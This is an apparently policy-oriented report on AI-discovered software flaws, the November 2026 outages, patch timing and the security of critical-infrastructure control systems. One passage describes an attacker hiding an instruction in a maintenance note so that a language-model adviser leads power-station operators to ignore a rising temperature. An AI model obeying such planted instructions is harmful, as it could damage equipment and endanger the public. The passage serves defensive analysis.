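AI is most likely to remove flaws faster than it adds them in software whose maker has the staff to write patches and can install them without waiting for the user. The desktop version of Google's Chrome browser, which normally updates itself, received 3,686 security fixes between January and October, against 270 in all of 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Its users get most of the benefit of AI's discoveries and are exposed only briefly. Customers of hosting companies that patch for them are in a similar position. The gain will last only if these companies also keep new flaws out of what they release.

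Organisations that install their own patches benefit from AI if they can patch within days. A large bank can pay for this, but most of the self-managed cloud sites in IPinfo's study still showed no fix for a PHP flaw more than a week after CISA listed it as exploited. For now, AI probably leaves the owners of such sites worse off. Automatic updates would help many of them more than better tools for finding flaws would.

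AI increases the risk to systems that nobody patches, because the number of flaws in them stays the same while finding those flaws gets cheaper. The AI use in Forescout's study cost between $1,200 and $2,300, and some of the affected products no longer have a vendor. Such devices often run for many years in factories, hospitals and buildings, so operators of essential services may own more of them than most companies do.

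In March, for example, Copeland stopped publishing patches for a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. When VulnCheck published flaws in it, the first attempted attack on a decoy came an hour and 40 minutes later, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Owners can replace such equipment or disconnect it from the internet, but may not do so until something goes wrong. After attackers tampered with refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets in October, the number of publicly accessible online control panels in France from another manufacturer, Danfoss, fell from 1,324 to 131 in about a month. IPinfo found that the owners had taken the panels offline without updating them.

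## The outages of November 2026

Over about a week in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, several large banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency. Many people blamed AI. The email and air traffic failures could be called systemic because they spread far beyond the organisations where they started, but whether all the failures had a shared cause is a separate question.

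People who blamed AI could mean any of three things:

- Attack. Someone used AI to bring the systems down.
- AI-generated code. The systems failed because of a mistake in code that a model had written.
- Hasty patching. AI had found so many flaws that organisations installed patches faster than they could test them.

There is fairly good evidence of hasty patching at the banks and somewhat weaker evidence of it at the NSA. No public evidence supports the other two explanations.

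| Service | Date | Effect | Official cause | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 November | Email failed for almost 24 hours in more than 70 countries | A hidden defect that appeared under heavy load | None found |
| US air traffic control | 13 November | No normal departures for over four hours | Bad installation of a router | None found |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Customers could not reach their accounts | Software errors | Moderate, through hasty patching |
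| Bank of America | Week of 16 November | Disrupted banking services | Security patching, according to its chief executive | Fairly strong, through hasty patching |
| NSA | Known by 18 November | Trouble on a classified internal network | Routine maintenance | Moderate, through hasty patching |

### Microsoft 365

About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, a package of email, chat and office programs. Its email service, Exchange Online, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The failure disrupted hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' surgeries and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records. One consulting firm estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

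The failure began in the gateways, the servers that receive users' connections and pass them to the right service. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, described the sequence in a public post, which Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports in detail.

1. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateways that contained a defect. Under heavy load, the defect made many tasks wait for the same shared resource, which programmers call lock contention. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer ones.
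2. About 15 hours before the outage, the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved from a separate set of gateways to the ones that also served Exchange Online.
3. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service. Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, while Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) calls it planned maintenance.
4. When North American use reached its daily peak, requests piled up and some servers stopped responding.
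5. Microsoft's systems automatically sent the users of those servers to the remaining ones, which then overloaded in turn. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

The last step was so destructive because each server that dropped out left more load for the rest. Suppose 100 servers normally share the load equally. With 14 out of service, each of the other 86 carries 16% more than usual, even before the Teams traffic arrives. If another 20 freeze, each of the remaining 66 carries 52% more than usual. Once only 20 are left, each carries five times the usual load.

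None of the three conditions would normally have caused trouble, and two of the steps were safety measures. Microsoft keeps two sets of gateways so that a service such as Teams can switch between them, and it reroutes users when a server breaks so that they don't notice. Both measures protect against the failure of individual servers, but they made things worse here because every server had the same defect. This is called a common-mode failure, and the CrowdStrike outage was another example.

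Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but a separate problem that Lamanna did not describe stopped them from working. Repair was slow, partly because waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as it came back. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* also quotes Lamanna as saying that the usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update and install it on large blocks of servers at a time. Teams and the office programs recovered before Exchange Online because they could move off the faulty gateways and it could not. Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and to divide the gateways' capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

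Microsoft quickly attributed the outage to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Its final report also ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in saying AI wasn't involved, and outsiders can't check who or what wrote the July fix. But its account explains the failure without AI, and nobody has produced evidence against that account.

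Hasty patching doesn't explain the outage well either. Microsoft released the change over several weeks, following its normal procedure for safe releases, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft also traced the defect to an earlier network capacity upgrade, which seems unlikely to have been an emergency security patch.

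### Air traffic control

On the afternoon of 13 November, air traffic controllers across the United States began intermittently losing radar and radio signals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m., according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). It was the longest such stop since the attacks of September 2001. The signal losses affected 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude aircraft. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely because some radar and radio channels kept working.

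#### The router

The trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing copper wiring with optical fibre. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary explanation that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress on 1 December. A technician had tried to install a new router at the site on 21 October and given up. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly. He "forced it through", in Bedford's words, and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

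Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That was too many for the older parts of the FAA's network, though modern equipment could easily handle them. A similar router that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, a few weeks earlier added to the traffic.

The router was probably not faulty, although early reports often said it was. The manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), said of its routers, "They did not fail". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the router was sound and that L3Harris had configured and placed it badly, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch from copper to fibre.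 It said it had asked the manufacturer to change the software, but HPE said it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

Everyone who has explained the outages has something to lose. L3Harris receives roughly $1 billion from the FAA to maintain the network. Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, so stressing the age of the equipment helped his case. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate both the contractor and the FAA's supervision of it. In all of the explanations, though, a change at one remote site overloaded a network that should have been able to contain it. Bedford acknowledged that the network's design was partly at fault.

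#### How many flights

Published counts of cancelled flights range from 5,000 to more than 20,000, mostly because they cover different periods. The tracking company FlightAware had counted 5,000 by 8 p.m. on 13 November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). It later counted 9,132 for the whole day, while the FAA counted about 12,462. Airlines cancelled more than 6,600 flights on 14 November and about 1,300 on 15 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026).

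Adding the weekend's cancellations to FlightAware's first-day figure gives about 17,000, and adding them to the FAA's gives about 20,400. This difference may explain why Reuters reported more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and The Wall Street Journal more than 20,000. Both totals include flights that airlines would have cancelled anyway. Airlines normally cancel about 3.4% of US departures, or roughly 900 to 1,400 flights on days with as many departures as that Saturday and Sunday.

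#### The suspicion of AI

The FAA had recently begun introducing SMART, an AI-assisted software tool, and many people immediately suspected it. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection the same day. A company's denial is weak evidence, but the later explanations from the FAA, L3Harris and HPE don't involve the tool.

The FAA found no evidence of an attack. The network has no connection to the internet, so an attacker would have needed someone inside an FAA facility, according to Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*. The router was part of a modernisation programme that began last year, so its installation was not a rushed response to a flaw found by AI. It was still one of many changes to an old system. L3Harris had installed 400 of the new routers, of which 69 were in operation, and the plan is to convert more than 3,600. The FAA has suspended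 further installations.

### The banks and the NSA

JPMorgan Chase customers lost access to their accounts on Monday, 16 November, in a failure that also affected other banks. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages the same week. *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blamed software errors. The NSA described trouble with a classified communications network as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance".

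The Washington Sun then reported a different explanation. Three people familiar with private talks in Congress said bank executives and the NSA had told lawmakers that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. According to the summary of the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), the banks and agencies were using AI models to search their own software for flaws, and they rushed the fixes because attackers have similar models. A congressional official said organisations were trying to install many patches at once.

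The public and private explanations can both be true. Organisations often install security patches during routine maintenance, and a patch that breaks a banking system is a software error. The public explanations leave out why the maintenance was necessary and what the error was.

Three people have supported the private explanation under their own names, with differing degrees of knowledge:

- Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said that the disruptions were not due to a cyberattack or foreign interference. He attributed them to "how quickly artificial intelligence is changing the cybersecurity landscape", according to Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. His spokesperson connected botched patches to the NSA's outage as well as to those at the banks, as Forlini reports.
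- Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, said that security patching in response to AI was causing the recent banking glitches, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. He also assured customers that their money was safe.
- Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who has also worked at the NSA, said that installing several patches sometimes leads to outages and added: "I suspect that is what occurred here."

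Moynihan's statement is the strongest, because he spoke publicly and runs one of the banks that failed. His bank had also assigned about 4,000 people to patching, so the strain was real. Neuberger made clear that she was guessing, and Warner's information presumably came from the same kind of briefing as the Washington Sun's.

Even so, none of these accounts names a patch, the flaw it was meant to fix or the system it broke. An executive may also prefer to tell customers that the bank was hurrying to protect them rather than admit that an engineer made an ordinary mistake. The US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, plans to verify what the banks told it, according to Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). Its findings would be better evidence than any of the statements so far. For now, hasty patching is the most likely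 explanation for at least some of the banks' outages and a plausible one for the NSA's.

### One cause or several

On 18 November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that there was no indication so far that the outages were related. The day before, the head of the bank regulator had called JPMorgan's outage "an isolated incident". Later evidence supports Clayton on the Microsoft and FAA outages, since the July defect and the router in Arkansas were unrelated. Warner's explanation, which he gave before Microsoft's final report and Bedford's testimony, seems too broad for the same reason.

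But separate failures can still have something in common. Suppose three services each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in any given week, independently of one another. All three fail in the same week once in a million weeks. If a heavier load of patches raises each chance to 3%, that happens 27 times as often, even though there is no shared flaw to find. This connection is weaker than the shared flaws and suppliers discussed earlier, and Clayton's statement doesn't exclude it.

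The detailed explanations of the Microsoft and FAA outages point to tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part of a system quickly reaches the others. In both cases, a change that seemed harmless led to an overload, and a backup arrangement spread it further. The backup was the automatic rerouting of users at Microsoft and the old copper line at the FAA. Each was a systemic vulnerability, since it affected passengers and hospitals far away. Neither failure required a flaw written or found by AI.

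The outages that week don't support the claim that AI-generated code is already bringing down essential services. No company or official has attributed any of them to such code. In Microsoft's case, this is fairly strong evidence that AI-generated code wasn't the cause, because the company published a detailed report. The evidence is weaker for the banks and the NSA, whose explanations are too short to rule it out. AI-generated code may well have caused outages elsewhere, as most of the engineering leaders in Undo's survey reported.

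#### The case against blaming AI

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that people had blamed AI too quickly. It accepted that the outages at the banks and the NSA followed a rapid series of patches for flaws that AI had found. But it said that finding the flaws counted in AI's favour, because attackers might otherwise have used them to do much more damage. It described the outages as growing pains and warned that public anger could lead politicians to restrict or ban AI development, which would leave defenders without better tools than their attackers.

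The first part of this argument is reasonable, since a few hours without online banking does less harm than a large theft. But nobody has shown that the patches prevented one, and attackers never exploit most flaws, so some of the patches that caused outages may not have prevented any attacks.

The conclusion about regulation is weaker. If hasty patching caused these outages, the banks already knew of more flaws than they could safely repair, and a better model for finding flaws would have lengthened the list. The banks needed better ways to test and install patches. AI may also provide these, but doing so depends much less on having the most advanced models. Cato also notes that publicly available AI models are driving attacks, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

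### Patching now or testing first

The longer an organisation tests a patch, the longer attackers can use the flaw, but installing the patch untested may break something. A security executive quoted by Khaleej Times explains that emergency patches are especially risky because they often change basic components that everything else on the system relies on.

The choice can be put as an expected cost:

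expected cost = chance of an attack before the patch × cost of the attack + chance that the patch causes an outage × cost of the outage

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a successful attack would cost a bank $200 million and an outage would cost it $20 million. The chance that the patch causes an outage is 5% without testing, 2% after three days of testing, 1% after seven days and 0.5% after 30 days. The table shows the expected cost in millions of dollars for three flaws that differ only in how likely attackers are to use them.

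| Chance of an attack each day | No testing | 3 days | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (hard to exploit) | 1.00 | 0.43 | **0.27** | 0.40 |
| 0.05% (easier to exploit) | 1.00 | **0.70** | 0.90 | 3.08 |
| 0.5% (attacks already under way) | **1.00** | 3.39 | 7.10 | 28.02 |

For the flaw in the middle row, three days of testing raise the expected loss from an attack by about $0.3 million and lower the expected loss from an outage by $0.6 million. Four more days add another $0.4 million to the first and take only $0.2 million off the second. If attacks are already under way, the bank should install the patch immediately and accept a 5% chance of an outage.

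AI has made this choice harder. When a model can write a working attack within hours, a flaw that belonged in the first row of the table last year may now belong in the second or third. An organisation that is unsure which row applies will be tempted to treat every flaw as urgent. That is usually a mistake if, as VulnCheck's figures suggest, attackers use only one or two in every hundred published flaws. For a flaw in the first row, skipping the tests almost quadruples the expected cost.

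The number of patches also affects the risk of an outage. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outage, independently of the others, the chance of at least one outage would be 0.6% with 60 fixes and about 11% with 1,200. No organisation uses all of Microsoft's products, so the real figures would be lower, but the risk would still grow almost in proportion to the number of fixes. Staff also have less time to test each fix if the same team has to cover 20 times as many. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Like Talos, he thinks the surge will pass.

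Organisations can also avoid part of the choice by releasing a patch in stages, keeping a quick way to undo it, or switching off the vulnerable feature until the patch is ready. The FAA took a similar step after the ground stop. On about 60 other routers, it disabled the broadcasting function that had caused the flood. But Microsoft's July fix had gone through a staged release and then months of normal use. More time would not have exposed the defect unless somebody had tested the fix on newer machines under the right kind of load.

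The best delay also depends on how much an outage costs compared with an attack. If an outage in the example cost $200 million, as much as an attack, the best choice in the middle row would be seven days of testing instead of three. Air traffic control is probably closer to this case, since its network is hard for outsiders to reach and a failure stops flights across the country. An hour offline matters much less than a break-in for a public website that holds customers' passwords, so its owner should usually patch first.

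## When weak software becomes a national security matter

Weak software is usually a business risk, because the company that runs it decides how much verification to pay for and bears most of the loss if it decides badly. It becomes a national security risk when that decision exposes many other people to harm, as the failure that stopped American departures in November did, and when a hostile government could cause the harm on purpose.

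### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a national security risk from an ordinary business one.

- Does the harm reach people who never chose the product? Customers can leave a careless shop, which gives its owner a reason to be careful. A household can't choose the software in the local waterworks, so the operator is under no such pressure.
- Is there no substitute at hand? If another service can take over within hours, a failure costs money but people still get what they need. Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a shift in US policy towards making any single component less critical, partly by building in spares.
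- Is recovery slow? People get through short failures on reserves. A hospital with generator fuel for 48 hours loses little in a one-day blackout but may have to evacuate on the third day, so a failure that lasts three times as long can do far more than three times the harm.
- Would a hostile state gain? Criminals mostly want money and have little reason to launch attacks that don't pay. A government may want to cut off power during a crisis, and may break in years earlier to be ready. The absence of past attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

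A software weakness becomes a national security matter when exploiting it would harm people outside the affected organization and benefit a hostile state. The problem is urgent if the software has no substitute and recovery would be slow.

| Test | Vibe-coded shop website | Library used by most banks | AI adviser in a power station's control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people who never chose it | Little | Yes | Yes, if bad advice stops or damages the plant |
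| No substitute | No | Yes, in the short run | Only if staff can't work without it |
| Slow recovery | No | Probably weeks | Only if equipment breaks |
| Gain for a hostile state | Hardly any | Yes | Yes |

The shop's website may well contain a SQL injection vulnerability, and its customers may lose their data. That is serious for them, but the country can do without the shop for a month. If the AI tool's provider also hosts the sites the tool builds, it is a shared supplier and a break-in there would be more serious, but people could still buy most things elsewhere.

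A shared software library is the clearest example of how weak software can become a national security matter. Suppose a few volunteers maintain a package that most banks use to read payment messages, and they accept an AI-generated change with an exploitable flaw. They might publish a patch within a day, but each bank would still have to test and install it. Until then, customers would have few safer banks to move their money to, because most banks would have the same flaw.

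In *Operation Patchlight*, Brundage calls open-source security a "classic market failure" because many users rely on the same code and count on others to find the bugs. If, for example, 40 banks each saved an expected $500,000 from a yearly $2 million audit of a library they all use, no bank would gain by paying for the audit alone, although together they would save $20 million. Regulators could push the banks to share the cost. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency recently published a framework for supervising banks' use of AI, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. But bank regulators have no comparable power over the volunteers who maintain open-source code.

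The AI adviser is the hardest case because the answers depend on how the plant uses it. Suppose a language model reads sensor data and maintenance notes and recommends what the operators should do. If they can check its advice against their instruments and work just as well without it, they can switch it off after a failure and lose little. If they rely on it, an attacker who hides an instruction in a maintenance note might get them to ignore a rising temperature. That could badly damage a turbine, which can take months to replace.

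Even then, the country might hardly notice the loss of one power station, because grid operators keep enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large one. Losing thirty stations at once because they all followed the same bad advice would be a common-mode failure, and it could exceed that reserve. It is hard to say how close any country is to this. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, which describes a project with the UK AI Security Institute, notes limited visibility of where operators use AI and how dependent on it they are becoming.

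These answers are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A human mistake in the banks' library would do the same damage. AI authorship matters only if it makes such mistakes more common, more widely shared or harder to catch.

### How operational technology differs

A software failure in an office usually loses data or wastes time, but a wrong command in a power station or waterworks can open a valve, overheat a boiler or contaminate a supply. Security software that locks a suspicious user out of a laptop does little harm, while a similar lockout in a control room could leave nobody able to stop a pump.

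The equipment is also much older. Control systems often stay in service for decades, and many were built before anyone expected to connect them to outside networks. Some contain proprietary code that operators can't modernise without shutting down the system, according to American Security Project's *Cloud of War*.

Patching is harder for the same reason. Mondaq's *Iran Conflict Spurs CISA Warning For US Critical Infrastructure* explains that changes to such systems take more planning than changes to office computers, including a way to fall back if something goes wrong. A newly published flaw stays open for six months on average at a plant that can install patches only during a yearly shutdown, compared with about two weeks at an office that patches once a month. These delays stay the same even when an AI model can write exploits within hours.

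Attackers often don't need a sophisticated exploit. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should never have been connected to the internet, and some had default passwords or none. An attack on American water systems also involved an apparently AI-generated script, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window To Counter*. AI may have made that attack easier, but the known weaknesses were ordinary configuration mistakes, and there is no sign that AI-generated code in the water systems played a part.

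### Official advice on AI in these systems

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the British NCSC, published joint advice for operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It divides a plant's computers into levels, from sensors and controllers at the bottom to business networks at the top. The agencies expect the lower levels to use mostly predictive models that learn from sensor data, for example to forecast when a generator will need repair. They place language models mainly on the business side, where the models can work on data exported from the plant.

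Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise operators to:

- send data out of the plant to the AI system and give that system no permanent way back in;
- keep a person in the loop before AI changes how equipment runs;
- make sure the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual control;
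- have suppliers disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.

A power station that followed this advice could still use an AI adviser, but would not let it decide whether to override an emergency shutdown. However, if the operator always agrees with the AI, then in practice the AI is making the decision. To guard against this, the agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor.

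They also tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If a model checks 10,000 readings a day and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of them, a plant with one real fault a month will get about 300 false alarms for every real one. Its operators may well start to ignore every alarm.

The advice is voluntary and focuses on AI that runs in the plant, with much less on AI-written code in the plant's other software. An operator could follow all of it and still install a controller whose maker accepted AI-generated code without reading it.

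In April 2026, CISA and other US agencies published a guide to applying "zero trust" to operational technology (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*). Under zero trust, a system keeps checking users and devices even after they have entered the network. The NSA published its own guidance in October, mainly for military and other national security systems. It noted that AI in operational technology creates new risks and new openings for attackers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

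CISA's CI Fortify programme, launched in May, has the most demanding requirements. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift in How the U.S. Government*, operators should assume that in a conflict, attackers will already have some access to their control networks, and should plan to run safely for "weeks to months" without outside connections. Few operators seem close to meeting this standard. In a SANS Institute survey cited in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Manual operation is a different test, because a plant can run in isolation without it if local automation still works. But the plant would lose any AI adviser that runs on a supplier's cloud servers as soon as it disconnected.

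### Plans and the people to carry them out

In August 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, called for coordinated work on the software itself. Its paper *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) draws on discussions with more than two dozen experts and proposes a series of technical meetings, each on a four-to-six-week cycle. Practitioners from different sectors would review the findings of Project Glasswing and similar programmes, then write concrete guidance for operators who want to assess their software with AI.

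The short cycle makes sense because advice on AI tools can be out of date within months. Shared guidance would also save each operator from working out the same method alone. But a small waterworks with no security engineer would have little use for a longer list of flaws, even with good guidance.

A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 10 June would give CISA nine months to update the security plans for all 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure. According to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans, Defend Against Emerging* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), a presidential memorandum already calls for updates every two years, yet some plans are more than a decade old. The bill would make the two-year schedule law. It would also require CISA to assess each sector's risk from AI-enhanced attacks and from weaknesses in the AI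 supply chain. The bill lapses unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January.

Sixteen plans in nine months is almost two a month, from an agency that has lost about 28% of its staff. CISA went from 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. Warner and others round the loss to nearly a third. In a June letter, he wrote that states and companies had reported disrupted services, and that five of CISA's ten regional directors were only acting directors (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts That Are Leaving* (2026)).

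The administration argued that the cuts would return CISA to its core work and remove duplicated programmes. It also accused the agency of taking part in censorship. The administration's proposed budget for 2027 would cut roughly another $700 million and 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns about the agency's ability*. Little is known about the effect on security, which is partly why five Democrats asked Congress's auditors in August to investigate.

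More recently, the White House has changed direction. On 25 November, it announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to hire over 400 more and was exempt from the usual hiring limits. But six days earlier, a congressional hearing was told that the agency still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025 (MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). If that count already includes the 200, another 400 would leave CISA almost 600 short of its earlier level. New staff also can't immediately replace experienced people. By September, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

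CISA has meanwhile taken on more work. In October it published a strategy to 2030 that includes modernising operational technology and supporting software security, and it promised an implementation plan within 180 days (Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026)). Its ability to deliver all this depends more on its staffing than on the quality of the plans.

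### The case for faster adoption

The American Security Project, a think tank in Washington, sees caution about adopting AI as the greater danger. In October 2025, it argued that private infrastructure operators were "falling far behind" in AI and that this endangered everyone connected to them. Attackers can already use AI agents that explore a network and adapt to it without waiting for instructions. People alone can't monitor systems fast enough to keep up, so the think tank argues that operators need AI that monitors their systems continuously and that the government should help them get it.

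This argument is especially strong for operational technology. Where patches have to wait for a yearly shutdown, detecting an intruder early may be the best protection available. AI can also keep an inventory of connected devices, which would have helped owners who didn't realise that their water controllers were online. Refusing such tools is also a risk, even if nobody notices it until an attack succeeds.

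The think tank's figures are less convincing than its reasoning. It cites IBM research in which organisations with AI-assisted defences ended breaches 80 days sooner on average and saved about $1.9 million per breach. Organisations that buy such tools may also have larger security teams, so the tools may explain only part of the difference. The think tank also counted 21.4 million downloads of AI-assisted attack toolkits in six months, but security testers use the same toolkits, and download counts overstate the number of users. The claim that operators have far more computing power than their attackers is doubtful, since a small utility may have very little computing power and criminals can rent or steal it.

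CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges all users of business software to strengthen their defences, ideally within months. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a similar appeal in an open letter. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, pointed out that the companies asking governments to fund AI defences would be paid to supply them, as Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions* reports. He said this doesn't make the warning wrong, but asked whether hospitals and water utilities would get money to spend as they saw fit or subsidised access to particular products.

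#### Where the two sides conflict

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because they mostly have different uses of AI in mind.

| Use of AI | Advocates of faster adoption | Advocates of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Watching networks for intruders | Want it everywhere, soon | Accept it, preferably on data sent out of the plant |
| Searching software for flaws | Want it | Accept it, if someone can fix what it finds |
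| Acting against an intruder without approval | Lean towards it, because people are slow | Want a person to approve anything that affects equipment |
| Controlling equipment | Not their main subject | Want strict limits |
| Writing the software that operators use | Warn of flaws | Warn of flaws |

The American Security Project agrees that AI-generated code brings new risks to infrastructure and warns that an AI agent with broad permissions and little supervision could cause catastrophic failures. In their open letter, the companies asked organisations to set a higher standard for the systems they buy and build, including AI-generated code.

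The main dispute is over whether AI should act without human approval. An AI system that detects an intruder in a control network at night could cut the connection within seconds. Waiting for an engineer might give the intruder half an hour, but a mistaken cut could stop a working plant. The best choice depends on what the connection does. An operator can safely let AI block a supplier's remote login, since the plant runs without it, but blocking the link between a controller and its safety sensors should require a person's approval.

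The sides also differ on outside connections. Cloud-based monitoring is cheap and always up to date, but it requires an outside connection, and CI Fortify calls for operators to be ready to cut such connections. The American Security Project recommends that operators host their most critical systems themselves, which partly avoids this problem.

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, combines the two positions. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, it asks the government to strengthen basic security and to help operators adopt AI defences. Putting basic security first is sensible, because an AI monitor adds little to a water controller that anyone on the internet can access with a default password.

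### Who has a legal duty to check the code

The EU imposes the broadest duty. Its Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold there. As *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) explains, they must assess the risks, design their products to be secure and provide security updates for at least five years in most cases. As adopted in 2024, the act required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours, and to meet most other duties from 11 December 2027.

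The act neither exempts AI-generated code nor adds special duties for it. A manufacturer is responsible for a flaw whether an employee or a model wrote the code. This is probably the right rule, because the flaw does the same harm either way and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which of them wrote it.

The act covers products that a company supplies to others, so it generally doesn't cover tools that a firm vibe-codes for its own use, the area where Chismon of the NCSC expects the most growth. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, partly fills this gap by requiring operators of essential services to manage the security of systems they develop themselves.

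Kemper, a lawyer at a German public administration institute, is more worried about what she calls "vibe compliance". A company that lets AI write its software can also let it write the risk assessment and technical documentation. For example, the documents might state that every database query uses parameters while the code still pastes users' text directly into queries. The rules don't forbid automated risk assessments or require a person to think them through. Compliance depends on the outcome, which often becomes visible only after something has gone wrong.

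In September 2025, she wrote that prompting an AI can't find vulnerabilities and that only manual review leads to secure software. AI models have since found thousands of serious flaws, so that part of her argument is out of date. Her point about paperwork still holds, because a better model can also write more convincing documents. Regulators would learn more from testing the product than from reading its documentation.

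The United States has no general law of this kind, as Kemper notes, but some sectors have strict rules. Owners of the main power grid must follow security standards backed by penalties and regular audits, according to Mondaq. Other sectors depend more on voluntary guidance, lawsuits and contracts, which software companies often use to limit their liability.

In 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain signed statements from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, it withdrew that instruction and let each agency decide what assurance to ask for. The practices come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards. NIST's 2024 supplement on AI development treats human-written and AI-generated code alike because NIST assumes developers should check all code before use.

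A duty to check all code works only if companies have the capacity to check it, and a signature doesn't show that they have done so. In October the OT Cyber Coalition urged CISA to set a firmer requirement for the government itself, a binding directive on operational technology in federal civilian agencies. These agencies use more than 8,000 buildings with their own power, water and access controls.

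### Whether the national security label helps

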